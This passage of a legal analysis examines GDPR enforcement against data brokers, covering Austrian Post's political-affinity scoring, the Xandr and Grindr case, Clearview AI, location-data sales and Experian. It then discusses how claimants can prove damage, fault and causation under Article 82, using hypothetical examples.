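Österreichische Post, the partly state-owned Austrian postal company, is a close real counterpart to Marta's broker. It is also an address publisher and sells data for targeted advertising. From 2017 it estimated how receptive people were to election advertising from five political parties. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021) describes the method, which neither side disputed. Polling institutes asked people anonymously whether they were interested in such advertising, and recorded their age, education, income and place of residence. The company formed marketing groups from these traits and used the polls and regional election results to calculate how likely each group was to be interested in each party. It then assigned named people to the groups. Its files listed each person's name, address and date of birth, and rated their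 affinity to each party as "very low", "low", "high" or "very high". Political parties were among the buyers, and the company had not asked for anyone's consent.

After press reports about the trade, the Datenschutzbehörde opened an investigation on 8 January 2019. On 11 February it ordered the company to stop processing the party affinities immediately and delete them within two weeks. The company appealed, but by November 2020 it had deleted the data, apart from what it needed for expected lawsuits. The Federal Administrative Court therefore lifted the deletion order but kept the ban on using party affinities without consent. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, upheld the ban in December 2021.

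The company had argued that its figures described anonymous groups and were at most a guess about any individual. It added that if such guesses were personal data, nobody could publish election results either, because those also allow people to assign a voter to a group. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof replied that the company had attached a probability to named people, which an election analysis does not do, and that it did not matter whether the guess was right.

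The court's reasoning on Article 9 matters more for other brokers. The court held that the ban on processing political opinions covers suspected opinions too, because people can suffer discrimination for an opinion merely attributed to them. An indirect indication is enough if an average outsider would recognise it. Even a low score counts, since rejecting a party or being indifferent to all of them is also a political attitude. The Court of Justice reached much the same result in *OT* the following year.

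This partly answers the question of how probable a deduction has to be. If a company produces a score to indicate someone's politics, the score is sensitive whatever its value, so Marta's 61% would have been just as illegal at 10%. But the court also agreed that data do not become sensitive merely because someone could draw vague conclusions from them. It did not have to rule on the survey data and group statistics. Austria's highest civil court, whose reasoning it adopted, had left open whether collecting harmless details in order to infer an opinion is itself illegal. The case therefore did little to restrict the earlier steps of the inference pipeline.

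The fine was decided separately and took much longer. The authority imposed €18 million on 28 October 2019. According to Post & Parcel's *Austrian Post fined €18 million for selling customer data*, the authority also objected that the company had used data on how often people received parcels and moved house for direct marketing. On 26 November 2020, the day it confirmed the ban, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the fine and ended the proceedings on the formal ground that the authority had not named a person whose conduct could be attributed to the company. The authority appealed successfully, and in December 2024 the same court imposed €16 million, taking account of mitigating circumstances that had arisen since. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set the final amount at €13 million on 24 June 2026.

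GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling* puts the number of people affected at about 2.2 million, so the fine comes to roughly €5.91 per person. The original fine would have come to €8.18 per person. Both figures slightly overstate the fine for party affinities alone, because it also covers the use of parcel data.

The company had wanted the court to consider only the revenue connected with the violation, but GRC Report explains that the court used the whole group's annual revenue. This greatly raised the maximum fine. News.at's *Österreichische Post* (2026) gives the group's revenue for January to September 2026 as €2.31 billion, and 4% of that alone is €92 million. If only the revenue from party affinities had counted, the maximum would presumably have been the fixed sum of €20 million. The actual fine was far below the higher limit and equals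 about six weeks of the group's profit, which was €81.9 million in those nine months.

The court found gross negligence, although the company's data protection manager and data protection officer had reviewed the product and wrongly concluded that the affinities were not personal data. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's official headnotes, *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), this review reduced the company's degree of responsibility. The company could not avoid a deterrent fine by pointing to the earlier ban, because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that deterrence remained relevant to its address and direct marketing business.

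Most of the benefit to the people in the files came from the order of February 2019, which led to the deletion of their party affinities years before the courts agreed on a fine. The order did not end the address business, and it could not retrieve the copies that political parties had already bought. In 2021 the authority fined the company another €9.5 million over how it gave people information about their data, as Post & Parcel's *Austrian Data Protection Authority impose fine of EUR 9.5 million* reports. Some of the people affected by the party affinities also sued for damages.

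### Xandr and the users of Grindr

Austrian Post had calculated a sensitive trait, whereas the advertising company Xandr received one by learning which app a person was using. Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual, trans and queer people, sold advertising space through real-time bidding. When a user opens an app that sells space this way, an automatic auction for the space on the screen begins, and the app sends details about the user to an exchange, which passes them on to possible bidders. Xandr worked for both sellers and buyers in these auctions.

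The data could spread well beyond the company that first received it. According to PPC Land, the Norwegian court case against Grindr showed that one of Grindr's partners, MoPub, had 160 partners of its own. One of those, AppNexus (later renamed Xandr), reserved the right to share information with 4,000 more.

In January 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council, a public consumer organisation, worked with noyb to complain about Grindr and five advertising firms, including Xandr, on behalf of one Norwegian user. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. The Council had paid the security firm mnemonic to record what the app transmitted during the second half of 2019. Without those tests the user would have had little basis for a complaint. The Council's digital policy director says in Kaldestad's *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros* (2026) that none of Grindr's users would have known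 that Xandr existed.

On 2 October 2026 the Norwegian authority fined Xandr 92 million kroner, about €8.5 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) summarises the decision. Xandr had processed at least data showing that people were using Grindr, together with their advertising IDs and IP addresses. The authority regarded this as data about sexual orientation, for which Xandr needed explicit consent. The consent Grindr had collected was invalid.

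Xandr argued that it only followed Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for obtaining consent. The authority disagreed because Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from them. It found that both companies were controllers and that each had to check for itself that the consent was valid and covered what it did. If this view prevails, a broker that buys data would also have to verify its supplier's assurance that everyone has consented. noyb's *Privacy win* (2026) calls the decision a major blow to the industry, arguing that advertising firms hardly ever obtain valid consent.

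#### Deleted records and a limit of €20 million

The 54-page decision contains two findings missing from the authority's announcement. Rijo (2026) reports in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* that Xandr already knew about the investigation when it deleted records of what it had done with the data from Grindr. The deletion did not prevent a fine, because mnemonic had independently recorded some of the traffic. But an authority without such recordings would depend heavily on the records the company keeps, and under the accountability principle the company must be able to show that it complied.

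The other finding concerns the maximum fine, which the authority based on Xandr's own turnover and set at €20 million. This implies a turnover of no more than €500 million, though the actual figure is blacked out in the published copy. Had the authority used Microsoft's turnover, the maximum would have been several billion euros.

Xandr's ownership history probably explains the choice. The violations took place between July 2018 and April 2020, and Microsoft bought Xandr only in June 2022. It seems fair not to base a buyer's punishment on its own size when the violations came before the purchase. However, AT&T owned Xandr for almost the entire period, and a limit of €20 million leaves out AT&T's turnover as well. A large group can thus own an advertising firm while the firm breaks the law, then sell it during the investigation, without the group's turnover affecting the fine.

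The fine was fairly severe measured against the lower limit. It was about 43% of that maximum, and EDPB guidelines recommend a starting amount between 20% and 100% of the maximum for serious violations.

#### Almost seven years

The case took 2,453 days from complaint to decision. In *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine* (2026), Rijo counts three periods with no recorded steps, totaling 1,702 days, or 69% of the time. The authority does not explain these gaps, but it reduced Xandr's fine because of the delay, which Grindr's users also had to endure. The one-stop shop did not cause the delay, because Norway handled the complaint as a national case, with no lead authority abroad and no dispute before the Board.

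Xandr had three weeks to appeal, according to Chen's *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million* (2026), but it is unclear whether it did. Anadolu Ajansı's *Norveç, kişisel verileri izinsiz paylaşan Microsoft'un reklam platformu Xandr'e para cezası verdi* (2026) reports that a Microsoft representative said the company was reviewing the decision and that the violations may have predated its purchase of Xandr.

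Grindr's case shows how long an appeal can last. The authority fined it 65 million kroner in December 2021. Grindr lost before the Privacy Appeals Board in 2023, the Oslo District Court in 2024 and the Court of Appeal in October 2025 (Norwegian Consumer Council, *Grindr loses appeal*, 2025). If Xandr's case took the same route at the same speed, it would end in August 2030, more than ten years after the complaint.

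The clearest change for users came on 8 April 2020, less than three months after the complaint, when Grindr introduced a new system for obtaining consent in Norway. The authority examined only the period before that date, so its decision does not establish whether the new system was good enough. The decision also covers only users in Norway, although people in other countries used the same app.

### Clearview AI

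Norway's decision was against a company whose owner does a lot of business in Europe, whereas Clearview AI, an American company, has no office in the EU. Clearview has copied billions of photos from websites and social networks and converted the faces in them into biometric data. Police forces can upload a picture and search for others of the same person. Clearview sells searches rather than files on people, but like a data broker, it has no dealings with most of the people in its database.

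Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting data about people in their countries and to delete what it had. When Clearview did not comply, France added €5.2 million in 2023. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued. Together these four countries imposed €95.7 million. Austria's authority also found the processing illegal but did not fine Clearview.

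The legal case against Clearview was straightforward, because the company monitors people in the EU and uses biometric data to identify them. France took about two and a half years from the first complaints to fine it, much less time than Norway needed for Xandr. But Clearview maintains that European law does not apply to it. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unenforceable, and so far it has been. According to noyb in October 2025, Clearview had ignored the EU authorities, and none of them had announced a payment.

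Clearview did respond in the United Kingdom, where the authority had fined it £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal annulled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies, and it considered their activities outside the scope of the law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal rejected this reasoning and sent the case back. More than three years after the fine, the tribunals had decided only that the British authority was allowed to act.

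Since fines had not worked, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria in October 2025. Some deliberate data protection violations are crimes there, punishable by up to a year in prison. The Dutch authority had earlier said it was examining whether it could hold the directors personally liable. Managers in New York can ignore a fine against the company, but an arrest warrant would make it risky for them to travel to Europe. However, the complaint is only a request for prosecutors to investigate, and they may not bring charges.

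Clearview has been more willing to negotiate in the United States, where courts can reach its assets, and has settled a group claim there.

### Location data from phone apps

The authorities knew whom to pursue in the Austrian Post, Xandr and Clearview cases, but with location data, journalists had to find out who was selling what. In 2024 the German news site Netzpolitik and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk investigated the data marketplace Datarade. The broker Datastream offered them 3.6 billion location points from Germany for free, as an incentive to subscribe. The journalists could identify individuals from their movements. Ruschemeier notes on Verfassungsblog that giving such data away also counts as processing under the GDPR, so a free sample needs a legal basis just as a sale does.

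Later datasets showed that the sample was not an isolated mistake. In January 2025 the journalists and their partners described a dataset with 380 million location points from 137 countries, linked to about 40,000 apps. In November 2025 they reported on 278 million points from Belgium, some of which came from phones inside the European Commission and the European Parliament. Journalists could still obtain such data on staff of the institutions that wrote the GDPR more than a year after the first reports.

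The authorities had most success with the apps that collect the data. In early 2025 North Rhine-Westphalia's data protection authority got the operator of the weather app Wetter Online, one of the apps named in the January investigation, to stop passing on users' exact locations where this was not necessary. The change protects the app's users from then on, but it doesn't affect location data that brokers had already copied or the thousands of other apps.

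Acting against the marketplace, Datarade, is harder because it may fall outside the GDPR, and Ruschemeier finds no good substitute in other EU laws. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, mainly concerns content moderation for consumers and does not oblige intermediaries to monitor everything they carry. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems once they enter the market, but not the earlier purchase of training data. She recommends giving marketplaces basic duties to deal with obvious violations. Germany had another reason to take an interest, since Datarade had received money from an investment fund that the federal economics ministry mostly finances.

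Datastream, the seller, was an American broker, so even an authority willing to fine it might struggle to collect, as authorities have with Clearview. Ireland did fine Google €403 million for misusing location data, but Google has its European headquarters in Dublin and collected the data itself.

### Experian

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could easily find Experian, a large, well-known company with offices in Europe. In October 2020, after investigating for about two years, the ICO ordered Experian to change how it used personal data for marketing, but did not fine it. Experian had combined information from its credit business with public records and purchased data to build profiles of almost every adult in the country. The ICO considered this processing "invisible" because most people did not know about it. Two competitors, Equifax and TransUnion, changed their practices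 and withdrew some products, but Experian appealed.

In February 2023 a tribunal replaced most of the order. It thought the authority had misjudged how intrusive the profiles were, and that the worst likely result for a person was receiving a marketing leaflet that matched their interests. But it found that Experian had failed to notify about 5 million people whose data came only from public sources, such as the open version of the electoral register. After considering the cost of notifying them all afterwards, it required notices only for the future. A higher tribunal dismissed the authority's appeal in April 2024.

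In the Austrian Post case, the visible result of a party affinity was also a leaflet. But the Austrian courts asked what someone could do with the information, while the British tribunal mainly asked what usually happened. The law explains part of the difference, since Article 9 covers political opinions but not an interest in garden furniture. But the tribunal's approach also makes it difficult to regulate an ordinary marketing profile before anyone has misused it. A company can also save money by delaying the notices it owes people. Experian had failed to notify so many people that the tribunal was reluctant to make it notify them afterward.

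A later case in the Netherlands ended differently. In October 2025 the Dutch authority fined Experian's Dutch subsidiary €2.7 million for collecting data for credit scores without properly informing people. The data came from sources such as telecom and energy companies, and some people had to pay a higher deposit or could not get a contract. The authority could point to these effects, which are harder to dismiss than receiving a leaflet. Experian accepted the fine, had already stopped its credit scoring in the country and agreed to delete the database.

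### Time and money compared

The years in the table run from the complaint, or from the start of the investigation if there was no complaint. The last column is the fine divided by the number of people affected, where that number is public.

| Case | Years to first sanction | Years to end of appeals | Sanction | Fine per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian Post | 0.1 (ban), 0.8 (fine) | 2.9 (ban), 7.5 (fine) | Ban and €13 million | €5.91 |
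| Grindr, Norway | 1.9 | 5.8 | 65 million kroner | Unknown |
| Xandr, Norway | 6.7 | Unknown | 92 million kroner | About €850 if 10,000 people |
| Clearview, France | 2.4 | No appeal | €25.2 million and an order | Unknown |
| Experian, UK | About 2 | More than 5 | Order, mostly replaced | No fine |

The per-person figure for Xandr is only an illustration, because it assumes 10,000 affected users. The head of the Norwegian authority spoke of thousands, and if there were 2,000, the fine would be €4,250 each. Either figure is far higher than Austrian Post's, which suggests that authorities do not set fines at a fixed amount per person. A company that profiles an entire country therefore pays much less for each person than one that exposes a small group.

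These cases are also unrepresentative. They became known because journalists reported on them, an organisation paid for technical tests or an authority chose a prominent target. We can't tell from them how many brokers have never been investigated, or how many quietly dropped a product after reading about Austrian Post. Smaller cases get less attention. In 2026 Italy fined the data broker Lusha €2 million and imposed €7.72 million in fines for opaque credit scoring, according to ADVANT Beiten's *Privacy Ticker July 2026* (2026). In October the European Data Protection Board also listed an Italian fine of €7 million against the health data company IQVIA.

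A fine per person also does not measure what each person lost. Austrian Post's fine works out to €5.91 for each of the 2.2 million people in its files, including some who never received a leaflet and perhaps a few whom a wrong label harmed. The money goes to the Austrian state.

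## What a person must prove to win damages

Anyone in Austrian Post's files who wants compensation has to sue under Article 82 of the GDPR and prove that the company infringed the GDPR, that they suffered material or non-material damage, and that the infringement caused the damage.

A claim fails if any of these is missing. A broker that doesn't keep the records the GDPR requires has broken the law, but Marta can't claim damages unless that harmed her. Someone who loses a phone contract over a lawful credit score has no claim either.

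### Who has to prove what

In principle the claimant must prove all three elements, but the company often bears much of the burden of proof on the infringement. In 2019 hackers broke into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published data on millions of people. One of them sued because she feared that someone would misuse her data. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the break-in did not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its security was adequate. The agency would therefore lose on this point if the evidence was unclear.

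*Der Schadenbegriff des Art. 82 DSGVO* (Ettig, 2024) explains that this follows from the accountability principle in Article 5(2). *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non-Material Damages* (Arpalı) applies the same reasoning to other basic duties, such as having a legal basis and keeping data accurate. If that is right, Marta's broker would have to show the court why it was allowed to label her, but Marta would still have to prove that she suffered damage and that the label caused it.

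Once she has proved all three elements, the broker has one defence. Under Article 82(3), it is not liable if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for what caused the damage. The Court has interpreted this narrowly. The Bulgarian agency could not rely on it merely because criminals had carried out the attack. In *juris* (2024), a legal database company kept sending a lawyer advertising after the lawyer had objected, and blamed someone who had not followed its instructions. The Court rejected this defence because a company must make sure that its staff follow its instructions. In *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (2023), the Court described liability under Article 82 as based on fault, but courts presume fault until the company disproves it.

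### Claims over the Austrian party affinities

The first known damages award over Austrian Post's profiling of people's party affinities came before the authority imposed its fine. According to 2B Advice's *Austrian Post ordered to pay damages after data scandal*, a lawyer from Vorarlberg sued for €2,500. Freshfields' *Can I claim damages for hurt feelings under GDPR* reports that the lawyer argued only that being profiled in this way without notice or consent was disturbing. In August 2019 the regional court in Feldkirch awarded €800. According to datenrecht.ch, the court accepted that Austrian law does not compensate every unpleasant feeling, but it considered this one serious enough.

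The appeal court in Innsbruck reversed the decision in February 2020 and awarded the lawyer nothing. Freshfields' *Damages for hurt feelings under GDPR* gives two reasons. The lawyer had described the harm only in general words such as "uncertainty" and "disadvantage", without showing any specific effect. The court also required more distress than an "average data protection aware person" would feel about such an infringement. It did not explain who that person is or ask the Court of Justice whether EU law allows this requirement.

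Austria's highest civil court did ask this question, in a case brought by someone known as UI. An access request had revealed that Austrian Post had labelled UI as having a high affinity to the FPÖ, a right-wing populist party (VKI, *EuGH stärkt Verbraucherrechte im Datenschutz*, 2023). The company had not passed the label on to anyone. UI sought €1,000 in damages. The trial court found that UI was angry about the storage of the data and insulted by the label, but it could not establish any lasting emotional effect (noyb, 2022). The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop but refused damages (EU Law Live). The highest court was inclined to refuse them too, because it saw no consequence beyond the annoyance any infringement causes (Janisch, 2023).

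The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its first judgment on Article 82 in May 2023, in *UI contre Österreichische Post*. It held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness. National courts set the amount under their own national rules, as long as these do not treat GDPR claims worse than similar claims or make compensation practically impossible to get.

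This removed only one of the Innsbruck court's two reasons. The lawyer would no longer have to be more upset than the average person, but would still have to show some specific effect. UI had a better case than the lawyer on this point, because the trial court had found as fact the anger and the insult.

People who settled did better than those who went to court. About 2,000 people had registered with the litigation platform Cobin Claims, and Austrian Post agreed to pay them up to €2.7 million in total, or about €1,350 each.

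### How the Court of Justice defines damage

A claimant may now sue over minor damage but not over the infringement alone, so most later cases have been about the difference between the two. In the Bulgarian case, the Court held that fear of misuse can be damage even if nobody has misused the data. On the same day it decided *Gemeinde Ummendorf* (2023), in which a German municipality had published people's personal data on its website for three days. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the claimants relied on the disclosure itself and did not claim any distress. The Court held that they had to show they had actually suffered damage, however small.

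The fear must also have some basis. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), a shop employee handed a customer's purchase documents to the wrong person and got them back within about half an hour. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a customer cannot claim damages for a purely hypothetical risk if no outsider has seen the data. In *PS* (2024), which concerned a tax return sent to a couple's old address, the Court added that asserting a fear is not enough and that the national court must check whether the fear is well founded in the circumstances.

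The Court has consistently held that damages compensate the claimant and do not punish the company. The rules for calculating fines therefore do not apply, and multiple infringements increase the award only if they increase the damage. An apology can be enough, but only if national law provides for this and the apology makes up for the whole damage. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee had accidentally sent a message about a job application to an outsider. The Court confirmed that annoyance and fear can count as damage, and that how much the company was at fault does not affect the amount. So a broker that knowingly sells illegal data owes Marta no more than one that leaks it by accident, for the same damage, and the award does not depend on how much the broker earned from the sale.

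The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) is the most useful recent ruling for people in brokers' files. The case began when a man in Austria subscribed to a German optician's newsletter, asked for a copy of his data 13 days later and demanded at least €1,000 when the optician refused. The Court held that people can claim damages for a refused access request. It also held that uncertainty about whether a company is using a person's data can count as damage, if the person actually suffered from it and did not cause it.

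Suppose Marta's broker unlawfully ignores her access request. She has a copy of the request, the legal deadline has passed, and she can describe how not knowing has affected her. This claim is far easier to prove than any claim about how the broker scored her. The damages may be small, but in 2021 Austria's highest civil court upheld an award of €500 for an incomplete answer, as Janisch records.

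The EU's General Court has awarded very different sums in two cases against EU institutions, which are covered by data protection rules separate from the GDPR. In January 2025 it awarded €400 to someone whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred to the United States. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* reports that the case went to appeal. That October the court awarded €50,000 over a disclosure by the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF. According to JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*, the claimant had medical evidence and had lost the offer of a professorship, which was withdrawn with express reference to OLAF's allegations. The claimant still could not prove some other alleged damage to their career.

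### Loss of control

In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled that losing control of one's data is damage in itself, so people can claim damages without proving misuse, fear or other distress. In the case before it, unknown people had entered many phone numbers into Facebook's search function and copied the profiles it returned. According to LexBlog, the default settings allowed this even for users who had chosen not to show their number. In 2021 the data of about 533 million users appeared online. The court suggested about €100 for the loss of control alone. Users who can also prove psychological effects can get more.

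Whether the Court of Justice goes this far is disputed. In *Gemeinde Ummendorf* it wrote that a loss of control can "cause" damage, which suggests that the loss is not itself the damage. In *Brillen Rottler* it counted "mere" loss of control as a type of damage, but again required claimants to show that they had actually suffered such damage.

The German court defended its view in November 2025, in a case about a music streaming service whose former contractor had failed to delete user data that later turned up for sale online. *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026) summarises the reasoning. The court conceded that the wording of the European rulings varies, even between translations of the same judgment, but noted that the Court of Justice does not require any further tangible consequences. If loss of control only caused damage, rather than being damage itself,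 the German court argued, some other damage would have to come between the loss of control and those consequences, and it is unclear what that would be. Fear or annoyance seems an obvious candidate, so this argument is not conclusive. The court's stronger point is that the GDPR's recitals name loss of control as an example of damage and call for a broad interpretation.

The court also found that an earlier theft of the same data by hackers elsewhere does not rule out damage. Each further theft reduces a person's control, and an earlier one can at most lower the amount of compensation. This matters for brokers, whose records have often been circulating for years. However, the Bundesgerichtshof's *VI ZR 186/22* (2025) rules out compensation for a purely hypothetical risk of misuse. Allnutt and Becker think that claimants will probably have to show that an outsider actually accessed their data.

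### Why inferences are hard to sue over

These rules work best when people know that a company has leaked or published their data. Facebook users could learn of the leak from the news, and anyone whose phone number was in it knew what had been exposed. But an inferred score normally stays in the files of the broker and its customers. UI discovered the party label only by making an access request after journalists had exposed the trade.

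The harm may be equally invisible. Palmerini (2025), in *Data protection law and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of an algorithm that decides who sees a job advertisement. People it leaves out may never know the job existed. Even if they lost income as a result, they have no rejection letter, no date and no employer to name.

Suppose Marta does find out about her score and believes it is wrong. The error in the broker's statistics on shop visits, which raised her score from 44% to 61%, does not appear in her file. The accountability principle may help her. German courts also have a rule that a company must answer specific allegations about matters only it can know. Arpalı cites a Stuttgart decision that applied this rule in a case about scraped data, where the claimant could not know when the infringement had happened. But Arpalı adds that claimants cannot use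 the rule to search speculatively for evidence, and someone who cannot see the model may have only a suspicion.

She would also have to explain what damage the score did. If the broker never shared it, it is unclear whether she lost control of anything, because she never controlled a number the broker calculated. She could argue that she lost control of the magazine and location records when the broker combined them for a purpose she didn't know about. No ruling described here settles this. Her anger on discovering the label would be a safer basis for a claim, but compensation would then depend on whether she happened to find out.

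Causation is usually the hardest element to prove. Courts generally ask whether the damage would have occurred without the infringement. Suppose the broker illegally used Marta's survey answer to train its model. Without her answer, her score would have been 60.94% instead of 60.98%, so the illegal use made practically no difference to how anyone treated her. If the broker had obtained all 10,000 answers illegally, it could not have scored anyone without them, but Marta's score would then depend almost entirely on infringements against other people. Article 82 gives "any person" who suffers damage a right to compensation, which might include Marta, although the Court's rulings have concerned people suing over their own data.

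Even if the broker used Marta's own records illegally, she may struggle to prove that the resulting score caused her loss. A lender that bought the score and rejected her may also have considered her salary, her existing debts and three other scores. If it would have rejected her anyway, the illegal score did not cause the loss. The lender knows how much the score counted, but Marta would be suing the broker, which does not know.

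### Five brokers and one fraud

In another hypothetical case, someone takes out a loan in Marta's name, and sorting it out costs her €5,000. The application contains an old misspelling of her street and an income she has never earned. She recognises both from the replies to her access requests. Five brokers hold the same record, including the estimated income, because they all bought it from the same company. Assume that all five illegally let copies get out and that the fraudster used one of those copies. Marta can prove the infringements and her loss, but nothing shows which broker's copy the fraudster used, so the probability for each broker is 20%.

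If Marta must prove that a particular broker more likely than not caused the fraud, she can't do so for any of the five. She can sue them all together, but each can point out that there is an 80% chance that one of the others was responsible, so she recovers none of the €5,000. The table shows how more evidence would affect her claim.

| What Marta can also show | Probability for the most likely broker | More likely than not? |
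|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 20% | No |
| Two of the five were not the source | 33% | No |
| Three of the five were not the source | 50% | No |
| One is four times as likely as each of the others | 50% | No |
| One is five times as likely as each of the others | 56% | Yes |

The standard of proof differs between countries, and Arpalı notes that the EU has no uniform concept of causation. German courts normally want to be convinced of a fact, so even a 56% probability may not be enough. But section 830 of the German Civil Code can make several wrongdoers liable if one of them certainly caused the damage and any of them could have. That rule could help Marta in this simple example, but it probably wouldn't if the fraudster could also have obtained the record from a sixth company that had acted lawfully, which is quite likely because brokers resell data all the time.

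Marta can seek better evidence through another access request. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a different case against Austrian Post, that people can normally demand the names of the actual recipients of their data. If one of the brokers sold her record to a shell company, its answer might reveal the source. If the fraudster stole the record, the best evidence would be the broker's access logs. A broker that keeps poor logs breaches its own duties, but it may have a better chance of avoiding liability in this lawsuit than one that recorded every copy.

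She could instead claim for loss of control over her data. Each broker exposed it, and under the German rulings it doesn't matter that the others did so too. At €100 from each of the five brokers, she would get €500, a tenth of what the fraud cost her. Some courts might award less because the record was already in circulation.

### When one company must pay for all

Article 82(4) can make each of several companies liable for the whole damage, but only if they were involved in the same processing and each is responsible for damage the processing caused.

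If a broker and a phone company illegally run a scoring scheme together and it costs Marta €1,000, she can claim the full amount from either of them without working out how much each contributed. Whichever pays can recover a share from the other. This is particularly useful if the broker is bankrupt or based in a country where a European judgment is hard to enforce, since she can sue the phone company alone. The rule also covers a processor, such as a hosting company that stores the broker's files, if it contributed to the damage by breaking its own obligations.

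Liability is less clear in a chain of sales. If one broker illegally sells Marta's record to a second, which leaks it, both contributed to the damage, because the second would otherwise have had nothing to leak. But the second broker's storage may count as separate processing, for which the first is not responsible under Article 82(4). Marta might then have to rely on national rules about several people who cause the same damage.

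Article 82(4) does not help Marta against the five brokers. Each kept its own copy for its own business, so they were not involved in the same processing, and four did not contribute to the fraud. The rule spares her from dividing the damage among the responsible companies, but she must first show which companies those are. Removing that requirement would take a different rule on the burden of proof.

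### The case for strict proof

Companies and their lawyers argue that easier claims would mostly benefit people who have lost very little. *Schäden und ihre massenweise Geltendmachung* (Perner and Spitzer, 2023), by two Austrian law professors, gives German examples. One traveller sued because a booking company had forwarded data to a travel agency that already had it. Another person sued over a single unwanted email to a work address. A third complained that a three-day suspension from Facebook had impeded the development of their personality.

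Some claimants, whom CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR* calls "GDPR hoppers", seem to seek out infringements. The optician alleged that its newsletter subscriber had done the same to many other companies. In August 2025 the German Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice about another such case. Arpalı describes the concern as damages claims turning into a revenue model. A small shop may pay several hundred euros to avoid a lawsuit, whether or not the claim is justified.

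*Brillen Rottler* already gives companies two defences. A company may refuse even a first access request if it can prove that the person made it only to create a claim, and it owes no damages if the person's own conduct was the main cause of the damage. Courts should consider, among other things, whether the person provided the data voluntarily and how soon the request followed. Neither defence would help a data broker much, because the people in its files usually never gave it their data.

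Small awards can also add up to a large total. If Austrian Post paid €100 to each of the roughly 2.2 million people affected, the total would be €220 million, about 17 times its fine and roughly two years of profit at its 2026 rate. At the €800 that the Feldkirch court awarded, the total would be €1.76 billion. An authority must check that a fine is proportionate, but a court that looks only at the individual claimant cannot check this for the total damages. These totals assume that everyone affected claims and wins, but only about 2,000 people, less than 0.1% of those affected, registered with Cobin Claims.

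Defendants are only partly right when they also complain that they can be liable without having done anything wrong. A company that proves its security was adequate has not infringed the GDPR's security rules, even if hackers got in. But a company that was only slightly careless, or whose employee made an honest mistake, must compensate for all the damage. Most legal systems treat careless drivers the same way. Requiring the company to disprove its own fault, sometimes years after the event, is harsher. The justification is that the company has the records and the claimant does not.

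Requiring strict proof of damage keeps out some trivial claims, but it does a poor job of separating serious claims from minor ones. Someone who was briefly annoyed can simply tell the court so, and since 2023 the harm has not had to reach a minimum level of seriousness. But a person who lost a job or a loan because of a hidden score needs documents from the broker and its customer, and these companies have more to gain by withholding them when the loss is larger.

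## Rules that would move the burden of proof to the company

When only the company has the documents, a court or legislature can order it to produce them, or can decide that the company loses if they are missing. How much this helps depends on what the claimant can't prove. Suppose Marta stops commuting because she now works from home. A data broker's software detects from her phone's location data that the trips have ended and labels her "likely unemployed". The broker had no legal basis for using the location data. A bank buys the label and refuses her a loan. Another lender accepts her at a higher rate, which costs her €1,500 in extra interest.

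Through access requests, she has seen the label and learned that the bank bought it. She can prove that she has a job and what the more expensive loan cost her, but she doesn't know why the bank refused her, so she can't prove that the label caused her loss.

### What courts can do now

Apart from the presumption of fault, the GDPR has no explicit rules on the burden of proof in damages claims. National procedural law governs the rest. Arpalı argues that this leaves judges free to help people like Marta by combining the GDPR's accountability principle with Germany's secondary burden of substantiation, which requires a company to answer specific allegations about matters only it can know.

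The claimant must make a plausible allegation but does not have to supply the details. The company must make reasonable inquiries before it answers. If it just denies the allegation, a German court can treat the allegation as admitted. The accountability principle strengthens the case for using the rule against a data company. Such a company has to document its processing for the regulator, so it can hardly tell a court that it doesn't know what it did. Arpalı finds a similar idea in EU competition law, where the party closer to the evidence has to explain it.

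Marta could allege that the broker calculated the label from her location data and sold it to the bank before the refusal. The broker would have to say where it got the data, what it did with them and who received the result. If it gave a full and credible answer, she would have to prove that the answer was wrong, because the burden of proof stays with her. The duty to answer covers only what the broker knows or can reasonably find out. The bank's reasons for refusing her are in its own files, so she would probably have to sue the bank too.

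Little case law supports this argument. Arpalı cites the Stuttgart decision on scraped data and one from Oldenburg, but both concerned only when the infringement took place, which determined whether the GDPR applied. A company can give a date much more easily than it can explain a scoring model. Arpalı also wants courts to protect trade secrets, and rejects any use of the rule that would amount to presuming damage or causation.

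For claims based on fear or loss of control, Arpalı proposes a two-step test. The claimant must first identify which interest was harmed, within the rights to private life and data protection in Articles 7 and 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They must then explain, with reasons specific to the case, why the effect goes beyond the worries everyone has about data. Relevant facts include how sensitive the data are, who had access to them and how widely they spread.

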